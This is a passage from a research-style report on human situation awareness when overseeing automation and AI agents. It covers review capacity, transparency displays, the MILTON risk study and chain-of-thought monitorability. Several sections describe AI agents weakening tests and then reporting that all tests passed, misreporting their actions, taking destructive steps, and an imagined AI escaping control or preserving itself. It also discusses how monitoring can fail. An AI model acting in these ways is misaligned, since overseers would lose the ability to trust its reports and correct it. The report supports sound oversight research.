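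Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the hypothesis more directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off, so they doubted that results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to experts doing complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The effect concerns automation that takes real work away from people and then fails in a way they have to correct, so an experiment can miss it if either part is weak. This is a fair defence, but it does not show that the hypothesis holds for nuclear crews.

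The evidence supports a narrower claim than the conundrum. Automation that selects and carries out actions can leave people less ready for its failures, as happened to trained professionals in the two accidents. But the amount of automation does not by itself determine how much awareness people lose. That also depends on which parts of the work they keep, how often they practise, and what the machine displays about its own problems.

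Crews who steer ships from shore face the same problem. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) reviews 51 publications and describes operators who miss a problem because the automation has not flagged it, or who follow an automated instruction that is wrong. Josten calls for long-term studies of real operations, which could show how quickly skills fade when months pass between interventions.

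Research on driving suggests that automation makes awareness more variable rather than simply reducing it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% thought Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Endsley points out that both can be true, because a driver with less to do can look around more at some moments and stop paying attention at others. People judge their own awareness poorly, so they may not start watching more closely when they need to.

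## What changes when the automation is advanced AI

The automation on flight 447 and in the Tempe test car did one job, and investigators could later work out which design decisions had served people badly. Advanced AI differs in ways that matter to an operator. Nobody wrote its rules, its behaviour changes between versions, and it reports in fluent language. It also makes its own plans, and it works faster and in greater numbers than people can follow. An adequate picture requires that some member of the system holds the needed fact and that the fact reaches the person who must act, in time and in a true and usable form. These differences threaten different parts of that requirement.

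### Rules that nobody wrote

Once Uber's engineers understood why the Tempe software had lost track of the woman's path, they could change the code responsible. Most current AI agents use language models, which have no equivalent line of code to change. A language model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers acting together, which its developers train on text and practice tasks.

Operators therefore have to learn how an AI agent behaves by using it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* warns that people often form wrong ideas this way, and cites research in which such ideas were very hard to correct. Suppose an AI agent asks permission before each of its first ten file deletions because all ten file names contain the word "customer". The operator may wrongly conclude that it always asks before deleting a file.

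Distributed situation awareness requires some member of the system to hold the needed fact, and advanced AI puts this condition at risk. A log can record that an AI agent edited a file or ran a command. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that there may be no practical way to answer simple questions, such as why the agent chose a tool or changed its plan. An operator can do without the reason when the result is easy to check, but needs it more when judging whether the agent will behave the same way in an untried case.

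### The same name, a different machine

An operator's knowledge of an AI agent can go out of date overnight, whereas a speed card for an MD-80 stays correct for years because the wing stays the same. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, list several ways an agent can change. The developer may update the underlying model, rewrite the agent's standing instructions or give it new tools. The agent's memory of earlier conversations may also change which information it looks up and treats as important.

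An update to an AI agent can make the operator's understanding of it wrong, even if nobody sends a false message. For example, an operator may correctly believe in March that the agent asks before deleting customer files, but an update could make that belief false by April. The developer could send a notice of the change, but a notice can list only changes the developer knows about, and an update that improves one skill may alter a behavior that nobody was testing.

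Endsley recommends refresher training and wants developers to test each new version with the people who will use it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that operators cannot rely on one-time training and have to keep updating their understanding of a system. An organisation can also keep an old version until it has tested the new one on the tasks it cares about, but it then waits longer for improvements, including fixes for known faults.

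### Reports in fluent language

When one report gave low wind and another high wind, Yusuf's forest-fire network kept the conflict visible. An AI system summarising the same two reports might write, in an easily read sentence, that winds in the valley are moderate, even though no sensor reported a moderate wind.

According to Endsley, the cues people use to decide how far to trust information include its source, its age, the conditions under which it was collected, and whether other data conflict with it. A well-designed display can show all of these, but prose usually leaves them out. A summary of many sources may also be right in one clause and wrong in the next, with no change of tone.

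Fluent language makes a report easier to use, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the report is true. An instrument fault is sometimes visible because the needle jumps or two dials disagree, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. An advantage of language is that the operator can ask which reports disagreed, but operators are likely to ask only if they already suspect a disagreement.

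### Open-ended plans and team awareness

An autopilot has few ways to hold an aircraft at 35,000 feet. An AI agent that has to stop a program from charging customers twice could repair the payment code, change the database or rewrite a test, and it may switch plans halfway through. At the start, nobody can say which files it will change, because it has not settled on a plan. Designers also can't plan how to deliver a fact they did not foresee. When plans are open-ended, the system may therefore lack a fact that a person or machine needs, or fail to deliver it.

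Lou and colleagues argue that such plans strain the standard model of team awareness, which comes largely from Endsley's work. In that model, teammates learn to perceive, understand and project a situation in similar ways. When something surprises one of them, they talk about it, correct their ideas and come closer to agreement. In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) extended this model to AI teammates and relied on continuous feedback to keep shared awareness up to date. By 2026 they doubted that feedback would reliably do so.

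Endsley's three levels of situation awareness can still be used when the automation is advanced AI, but the operator has to look for more at each level. Perception now includes noticing turning points in a plan as well as finished results. Comprehension includes understanding how the AI agent has divided the job and whether the parts still serve the goal. Projection includes judging which goal the agent will favour when two conflict.

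For projection, they introduce the term "projection congruence", meaning the degree to which a person and an AI expect similar futures and give competing goals similar weight. Suppose an operator and an AI agent both have the information that a proper repair would delay a release by a day. The operator expects the delay, while the AI agent is working towards a quick patch that meets the deadline. A test that only compared their facts would find no difference between them.

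Talking may not close this kind of gap. An AI agent can revise its plan faster than the operator can follow, so the operator may correct a plan the agent has already dropped. Early choices also limit later ones, since a proper repair is harder after several hours of work have been built on a quick patch. What the agent shows the operator also shapes the operator's replies, and the agent then adjusts to those replies, so the two can agree without getting closer to the truth. Lou and colleagues call one possible outcome "oversight decoupling", in which the operator and the agent agree about the state of the task, but the operator has lost track of how the agent is making its decisions.

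The paper by Lou and colleagues is a commentary with no new experiment, and it covers only one person working with one AI. Human colleagues also change their plans without warning, although Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability restrain them. The paper's claim that an AI's objectives evolve is less convincing for most present work, in which the operator sets the goal and mainly the plan changes. Its claim that plans change is easier to accept because operators can see the changes.

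The distributed theory avoids part of the problem because it does not require members to have similar pictures of the situation. But testing whether their pictures are compatible requires listing in advance the facts each member needs, and nobody can complete that list when the plan is open-ended. Operators can still list kinds of action they need to hear about. Lou and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should have to get new permission before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources that nobody can recover, or hands work to another system.

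### More actions than anyone can check

Suppose one operator oversees eight AI agents. Each takes 60 actions an hour, and the operator needs 20 seconds to review an action.

- Actions per hour: 8 × 60 = 480
- Review time needed per hour: 480 × 20 seconds = 9,600 seconds, or about 2.7 hours
- Largest share the operator can check: 3,600 ÷ 9,600 = 37.5%

The rates are illustrative, but the number of AI agents is realistic. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several AI coding sessions at once. Running three at a time was most common. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except for one who described giving small jobs to 20 cloud sessions. With three AI agents, the same calculation gives exactly one hour of review per hour, so an operator who does anything else falls behind.

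Many actions would also take longer than twenty seconds to check. An average adult reads about 238 words a minute, or roughly 80 words in twenty seconds. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which AI coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while people read about five. A single agent writing without pause would therefore produce text six to nine times faster than its operator could read it.

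The 37.5% overstates how much the operator would understand. Some problems show up only when a person sees two actions together, for example when an AI agent weakens a test and later reports that every test has passed. If the operator checks actions at random, the chance of seeing both is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 14%.

Operators can do better by choosing which actions to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends setting in advance the points at which a person must decide, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. A person or another system still has to identify the risky actions among the 480.

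Better tools help people keep up, but people may use the time they save to run more AI agents. Long and colleagues built a tool that helps developers plan the work, keeps a log and shows each AI agent's status on a dashboard. They asked 16 developers to do short coding jobs with and without it. With the tool, the developers completed work at a 63% higher rate and said that keeping track took less effort. At their busiest moment, they also oversaw one more AI agent on average. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The study was small and relied on developers' own ratings of control, but it suggests that people can know how far each job has got without knowing enough to correct it.

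Designers could instead make every AI agent wait for approval. In the example, the operator can approve 180 actions an hour, so all eight agents would work at little more than a third of their normal speed. Waiting can also do harm. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm the choice. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and that a surge in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

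Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A staff large enough for an ordinary day can be too small when one event makes many machines send the same query at once. During the outage, people and machines could still communicate, but the answers did not arrive in time. The surge also delayed answers on the phone line for emergency crews, as Waymo acknowledged at a public hearing summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

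Waymo had designed these requests when its fleet was smaller. To fix the problem, it gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively and ask less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also means the cars make more decisions themselves, so the remote staff will know less about what the cars are doing.

### Endsley's five ironies of AI

In 2023, forty years after Bainbridge's paper, Endsley added five ironies of AI. The first was that AI is still not very intelligent. She said that ChatGPT could only rephrase stored information and predict likely words, and that machine-learning systems coped poorly with new situations and the physical world. People would therefore have to make up for these weaknesses.

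This claim is now out of date. AI agents write programs, run them, diagnose failures and repair them, which takes far more than rephrasing. Waymo has driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. *The AI Danger In the Making*, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) in March 2026, still called AI insufficiently intelligent for work on which lives depend, citing Endsley's paper and an article from 2021. HFES has stronger support when it cites newer evidence that AI agents take destructive actions and misreport what they have done. A highly intelligent system can still be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools or misuse real ones.

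Oversight does not become easier when the first irony no longer applies. An operator who knew the job better than the AI could spot its mistakes, but as Bainbridge warned, the operator's judgement is a weak check when the AI does the job better.

Endsley's second irony is that people understand an AI system less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Greater capability makes this problem worse when operators need to know why the system acted, because a system that can do more has more possible explanations for each action. Greater capability reduces the problem when operators only need to predict whether the system will succeed. For example, a developer may correctly expect an AI agent to repair a fault without knowing how it will do so. Endsley pictured systems that learn continually, whereas present AI agents change mainly through updates, new instructions and memory. Updates have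 dates, so an organisation can plan its testing around them.

The third irony is that more capable AI weakens people's ability to compensate for its faults. People pay closer attention when they expect a machine to struggle, as a driver does in heavy rain. A highly capable AI agent rarely fails, and its failures may come without a warning sign like the rain. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests in a row stop paying attention to them. They also cite experienced developers who treated a program as correct because it had passed its tests. The problem seems to grow as AI becomes more capable, although there are also fewer faults to compensate for.

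Endsley's fourth irony is that the limits and biases of more intelligent AI are hidden, so people can't tell when to use it. Unrepresentative training data can introduce biases without the developers knowing. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence about it, which can add their own bias to the machine's. A more capable AI can do more, but that doesn't show people where its limits are. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who relies too much on an AI agent when working in an unfamiliar programming language. The programmer is least able to check the agent's work in that language, and may not realise this.

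Endsley recommends building AI systems that can detect their own limits, which would weaken this irony. Waymo's cars already do something similar when they request confirmation, but events in San Francisco showed that a person also has to be free to answer.

The fifth irony is that more natural communication makes it harder to judge whether AI is trustworthy. Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false accounts of 80 out of 100 topics known for misinformation. The system tested dates from early 2023, so the figure is no guide to current error rates. But even if a system makes fewer errors, readers will still struggle to find them if it writes every sentence with equal confidence. Adding sources helps only readers who check them, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Whether this irony weakens will depend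 more on how designers present uncertainty than on how intelligent the system is.

### MILTON and the broken links

McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, looked for gaps in awareness across a whole system that had not yet been built. They imagined MILTON (Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network), an artificial general intelligence that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. An artificial general intelligence is an AI that can do a wide range of mental work about as well as people or better. MILTON controls driverless cars, road signs and surveillance systems, and communicates with road users through apps, radio and other media. The state government owns it, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it.

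The researchers designed MILTON in three online workshops, starting from its goals of safety, efficiency, protecting the environment and saving money, and from an existing model of how Australia controls its road system. Six of them then met for two days to draw the three networks used in EAST, and the other two reviewed the result.

| Network | What it contains | Links | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
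| Task | 5 main tasks, such as monitoring the roads | 15 | 0.75 |
| Social | 33 members, such as MILTON, police and cyclists | 546 | 0.51 |
| Information | 41 items, such as traffic status and MILTON's plans | 433 | 0.27 |

Next, they combined the networks by listing which information should pass along each link between two tasks or two members. To "break" a link, an analyst supposes that one of these items does not get through, and writes down what could go wrong. One of their examples works like this:

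1. The social network has a link from MILTON to the people who control it.
2. The controllers need information about MILTON's plans, so that they can compare these with what they programmed it to do.
3. The analyst supposes that the plans do not reach them.
4. The controllers then do not know what MILTON intends and cannot keep adequate control of it.

McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON might try to get human drivers off the road by influencing insurers to raise their premiums. Controllers unaware of this plan might notice only that crashes were falling and have no reason to object.

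One analyst worked through all the links and a second checked the results. They found 363 risks, 141 from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between members. A risk could belong to several types, so the columns below add up to more than these totals.

| Type of risk | Links between tasks | Links between members |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
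| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| Cost of the road system | 6 | 12 |
| Compliance with rules | 6 | 5 |
| Self-preservation by MILTON | 1 | 2 |
| Design | None reported | 26 |

Most of these risks are ordinary failures. For example, vehicle manufacturers cannot use crash data to design safer cars if they do not receive it. The 21 risks of losing control are more specific to advanced AI, and several arise when the controllers don't receive MILTON's plans, its reasons or information about its behaviour. McLean and colleagues also judged whether each risk would hold back improvements to MILTON, the road system or both. By their count, 362 of the 363 would, so this category is too broad to help set priorities.

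The study recommends that developers train such a system on complete and varied data, make it able to cope with missing information, and include human feedback in its reasoning. They should also give it rules for settling conflicts between goals, such as minimum and maximum priorities. The proposal closest to the distributed theory is "explainable SA", which would give controllers access to the AI's data, simulations and plans so that they could see what it was aware of. The study presents this as a requirement for designers and does not explain how to build it.

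In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues applied the same method and a related one to an imagined combat aircraft run by a general AI. They concluded that existing defence procedures could manage most of the risks of poor performance, but that safety managers had no experience of risks from an AI with the wrong goals or with superhuman intelligence. They called for controls on developers, within the AI itself, and in the wider system of people and organisations.

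The MILTON study gives designers a thorough list of questions, but its count of 363 risks does not measure danger. Eight researchers imagined the risks, nobody outside the team checked them, and the method does not estimate how likely each one is. The count also depends on how finely the analysts divided the information. Splitting "traffic status" into speed and congestion, for example, would have raised it.

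McLean and colleagues state that they included only links to and from MILTON in the social network, so they could not find risks that begin between, say, the police and a local council. But the published network has 546 links, and MILTON could have at most 64, one to and one from each of the 32 other members. They may have calculated their figures from a fuller network and then broken only MILTON's links, since every published example of a risk between members involves MILTON.

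The study is set in about 2050 because forecasts published in 2011 and 2016 put the arrival of general AI between 2040 and 2070. Those forecasts are now out of date. General-purpose AI agents already carry out long plans, and their operators need to know what those plans are, even though no single AI runs a state's roads.

The method also treats information as either passing along a link or not. In San Francisco, the remote staff's answers got through, but some came too late. An analyst could add delay as another way for a link to fail. False information is harder to add, because the analyst would have to consider what each member might wrongly believe as well as what it might not know. The published analysis would count a link as unbroken even if MILTON sent its controllers a convincing but false account of its plans.

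## Displays and explanations that show what an AI is doing

In the imagined MILTON scenario, controllers lost track of the system when its plans did not reach them. One possible remedy is to show a machine's plans and reasons on a screen. Researchers have tested this for more than ten years, first with robots and unmanned aircraft and more recently with AI agents, with mixed results. An AI's stated reasons may be false, which is a separate problem, but a display can fail even when everything on it is true.

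### During the work and after it

Transparency means showing what a machine is detecting, the reasons for its actions and its planned next steps while it is operating, whereas an explanation afterwards gives reasons for a result. An operator who sees that an AI agent is about to change payment code can stop it, but one who learns of the change from an explanation the next morning can only accept or undo it.

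An operator who has to supervise a machine needs it to be transparent in the sense that its inner workings are visible. Engineers sometimes use the word in nearly the opposite sense. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points out that a remote-controlled robot can be called "transparent" because it responds so quickly that its user forgets it is there.

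With AI agents, the line between transparency and explanation is less clear. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites a finding that software developers seldom watch their AI agents live and mostly review the work later. A good display therefore also has to help someone catch up after an hour away.

### Three levels of transparency

The best-known guide to what a display should contain is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It sets out what a machine would have to show to support each of Endsley's three levels of awareness. An "agent" here is any fairly independent machine, such as a robot that accompanies soldiers. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely success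 is and how uncertain the forecast is.

Suppose an AI agent has spent 40 minutes on the program that sometimes charges customers twice. Its display might show the following.

| Level | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| 1: what it perceives and is doing | 38 customers paid twice this week, each time after a slow reply from a bank. The AI agent is editing the file that sends payments. |
| 2: why | The program sends a payment again if the bank takes more than ten seconds. Numbering each payment would let the bank reject the repeat. A longer wait would slow every purchase. |
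| 3: what it expects | Double charges should stop at the bank used in testing. The result at the two other banks is uncertain. The next step is to ask permission to change the live program. |

An operator who knows that one of the other banks ignores payment numbers can now see that the repair will not work there. Neither the operator nor the AI agent had enough information to find this fault alone. If the screen had shown only level 1, the operator would have seen just a reasonable-looking edit to an appropriate file.

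Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three of their own levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Leaving out the reasoning saves time, but the operator loses the chance to notice a mistake in it.

Level 2 information can be shown graphically as well as in text. Chen and colleagues describe a map of unmanned vehicles on which a larger icon means that a vehicle can reach the target sooner, and a more solid icon means that it is better equipped for the job. If the planning software does not choose the nearest vehicle, the operator can quickly see from its faint icon that it is less well equipped.

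Uncertainty is harder to show. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although it cuts failures from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues found that no way of presenting such figures was clearly best, but suggested using ranges and graphics instead of single probabilities, and training the people who read them. In one air traffic study they cite, colours and symbols showing the likely error in an aircraft's speed and heading helped more than a single probability, even when it came with the logic behind it.

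They also warn against judging a display by how much people trust the machine, because a good display should lower trust in an unreliable machine. Operators should accept the machine's proposals when they are right and reject them when they are wrong, so experiments need to count how often operators do each.

### What experiments with older machines found

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), an influential early test, had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a planning program recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The program's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions, so a person who always took it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

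People performed better as transparency increased, and they did not take longer or report more workload. Earlier research had suggested that better decisions would take more time and effort. Trust also rose, though by Chen and colleagues' standard higher trust is not a success in itself.

The program made errors when its plans missed outside information, such as intelligence reports and the commander's intent. A participant who had that information could find the error by comparing it with the program's reasoning, much as the operator in the payment example did. This is a favourable case for transparency because the person has independent information to check the program against.

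Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more than 1,500 papers and found 17 experiments, published from 2014 onwards, that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. The benefits of transparency depended on the task.

| People's task | Experiments | Typical result of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | Better at accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones; no added workload |
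| Supervise and step in | 5 | Often better awareness and performance; mixed results on workload |
| Only monitor | 6 | No clear pattern; hardly any data on performance |

There is little evidence on monitoring, which matters because monitoring is the job that automation most often leaves to people. Nobody had to act in the monitoring experiments, so researchers had little performance to measure.

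Three experiments with licensed nuclear operators show how much the placement of information can matter. Skraaning and Jamieson first put signs of automatic activity next to the pumps and valves concerned. In the second experiment, they added spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. Operators did better and found the work easier in both experiments, and they reported better awareness when the messages explained why equipment had failed. The third experiment used an automatic system that ran the whole plant and displayed its activities on separate screens. These screens brought no benefit, and operators noticed fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not follow the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention away.

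Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without experience of the job, and some had as few as ten participants. Van de Merwe later led a test in which 34 ships' navigators interpreted the decisions of an automatic collision-avoidance system. The dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload, and presents this as support for the approach.

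People do not always like the displays that help them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that when designers added information about uncertainty to another interface for directing unmanned vehicles, users performed better but seemed to consider it less usable. Designers who rely on users' opinions might remove information that improves decisions.

### Too much to read

In most of these experiments, transparency meant adding a few icons, lines or short messages to a screen. An AI agent can leave hundreds of steps of text, commands and screenshots, so the finding that transparency adds little workload may not apply to such agents.

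In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Participants found much of this wordy and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium four times. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the child's price because it could not find the actual one, and only three participants noticed.

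The usual advice is to show a short overview first and let people open the details they want. *From Review to Reuse* draws the same principle from earlier studies, and adds that people should be able to trace a failure to the step where it happened.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a layered display of this kind. It separates an AI agent's reasoning from its actions, shows how long each part of the job took, and puts technical details in separate tabs. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two finished runs, using the new display for one and an existing dashboard for the other. Both displays contained the same kinds of information. With the new display, people averaged 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. They also reported less mental effort and frustration.

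The experiment had only eight participants, and one very low score on the old dashboard accounts for part of the gain in accuracy. But it shows that changing only how facts are arranged can make them easier to find. Participants answered questions about what the AI agent had done, such as which files it had produced, but not about whether it had done the job properly, which is usually what the operator has to decide.

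### Detail that does not fit the job

A short, clear display can still fail to give people the information they need. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary for finished web tasks and asked 12 people whether the AI agent's answers were correct. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A written summary gave the answer with links to evidence. A checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer and then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

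| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Written summary | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart showed the process accurately, but people often decided that an answer was right because the process looked reasonable. An AI agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price. The checklist directed attention to the result, and people praised the list of assumptions because it showed where the AI agent could have chosen differently. Some complained that it removed the result from its context, and they went back to the full record more often. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

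The right display also depends on the person using it. According to *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), people who know a task well can often infer a machine's intentions from its visible actions, while people new to the task need to see the machine's reasons or forecasts. For example, an experienced payments engineer supervising an AI agent might need only the name of the file it is editing, but a shop manager would need to know how the edit will affect customers.

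In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), some builders of systems in which several AI agents work together objected to showing the agents' exchanges as a group chat just because the agents pass messages to each other. A business process may be easier to follow as a diagram of who handed what to whom. The study concludes that such systems need layers of transparency for developers, users and the institutions accountable for them.

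### Explanations that persuade

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into a full display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original, and half the answers were wrong. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the original. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more right answers.

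With the new display, people who caught an error did so faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The green ticks beside completed requirements may be partly to blame. A tidy display can make it look as if somebody has already checked the work, but the researchers had based the ticks on the AI agent's own account.

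*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) isolated the effect of the explanation itself. The researchers recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers split participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group different material with the answers. One group saw a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer.

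| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The last column is derived from the published accuracy scores. Seeing only an argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing arguments for and against it made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

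Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. This seems too strong for the traces, since most of the additional answers people accepted were right. People who saw a full trace were right 60% of the time overall, the same as people who saw both sides, but they were more likely to accept a wrong answer. That matters more for a drug dose than for a film recommendation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

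The traces and their summaries seemed to help most when people were already familiar with a problem. The two-sided arguments worked best when people doubted they could solve it. This fits the experiment with unmanned vehicles, where people could compare the program's reasoning with outside information. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the operator can check, because otherwise the operator can only judge how convincing it sounds.

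Letting people take part in the work does not reliably solve this. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using AI agents for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the study varied whether people could take part in each stage. Involvement helped people repair poor plans and correct mistakes during execution. But it did not make their trust match the quality of the results, and they could trust a wrong plan because it looked plausible. Involvement also took more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse in some tasks.

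Designers can make explanations less one-sided by showing the strongest argument against a result, the assumptions behind it and any information the AI agent looked for but did not find. Palod and colleagues also cite a finding that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies in the explanation. Sources help only people who check them, but a visible contradiction is less likely to give people false reassurance.

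### What the National Academies recommended

In 2022 the National Academies set out seven research objectives for awareness in military operations and human-AI teams. They wanted displays tailored to each person's role, with filters that let people see what a colleague sees and how the colleague interprets it. They also asked for ways to detect attacks on information, such as an enemy feeding false data into a system. Where an AI works too fast for anyone to stop an error in time, they wanted people to be able to recognise a developing problem, then switch the AI off or change how it behaves.

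For awareness of the AI itself, their list went beyond Chen and colleagues' three levels to include the AI's assignments, its ability to do the task and the validity of its data. The newer displays meet part of this request by making an AI agent's status and actions easier to find, but they have done less to help people recognise bad results.

The National Academies also asked how much awareness people and AI systems need to share, and whether an AI works better when it tracks its operator's state. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* had already extended the three-level model to cover two-way transparency. An AI agent that detected its operator had been away for an hour could first report what had changed. This feature would need testing because the agent would also decide what the operator no longer needed to hear.

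Another objective was for AI to recognise its own limitations and hand work over in time. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, are preparing to test a program that learns how experts make decisions and estimates when its own advice is likely to be wrong. So far they have tested only the task without the program, by having 35 people classify ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect. The participants got about 81% right, and when wrong they tended to choose the less threatening category. The next phase is meant to test whether people make better use of advice that comes with an estimate of its reliability.

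The last objective, AI that can model a complex situation and switch between goals, has advanced fastest, as current AI agents show. Research on the people who work with them has been less even. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experiments and other studies with people, published between 2015 and 2025. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust, then explainability and transparency. The review calls for studies that follow teams over long periods in real work. A one-hour experiment can show whether a new display helps people find an error, but not whether they still open the details after the AI agent has been right for six months.

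## Whether an AI's account of its reasons can be trusted

A clear display of an AI agent's reasons will still mislead the operator if the reasons are false. Operators can usually check what an agent did, because it leaves changed files, test results and log entries behind. It is much harder to check why the agent did it, because most of the evidence is the agent's own words or hard-to-interpret measurements of its internal activity.

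Suppose the AI agent repairing the double charges stops working on the payment code and rewrites a test. The operator can see both steps in the log, compare the old test with the new one, and run them both. But the edit could look the same whether the agent rewrote the test because the test was wrong or because it could not get the program to pass. If the test was wrong, the operator can move on, but otherwise they should probably check every other test the agent has touched.

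Unlike the software in the Tempe car, a language model contains no written rule to look up. To find out why an AI agent did something, an operator can read the reasoning trace it wrote as it worked, ask the agent, or use interpretability methods, which examine the activity inside its neural network.

### Why the reasoning trace is worth reading

A language model writes one token at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each. On a hard problem it does better if it writes out intermediate steps, which it can then use as it continues. The trace of these steps may therefore be part of how the model reaches its answer, whereas an explanation it writes afterwards cannot be.

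*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the ability to monitor a model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, as "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the paper, an unusual degree of agreement among competitors.

One reason to call the opportunity fragile is that models might no longer need text to reason. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that developers have a commercial incentive to build such models, since they could be more efficient and more capable. Nobody has confirmed that a leading model reasons entirely without text. Press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is designed to do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed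 this.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers assess a model's reasoning trace for faithfulness and monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning the model used. Monitorability is whether a reader can work out from the trace what they need to know about the model's behaviour.

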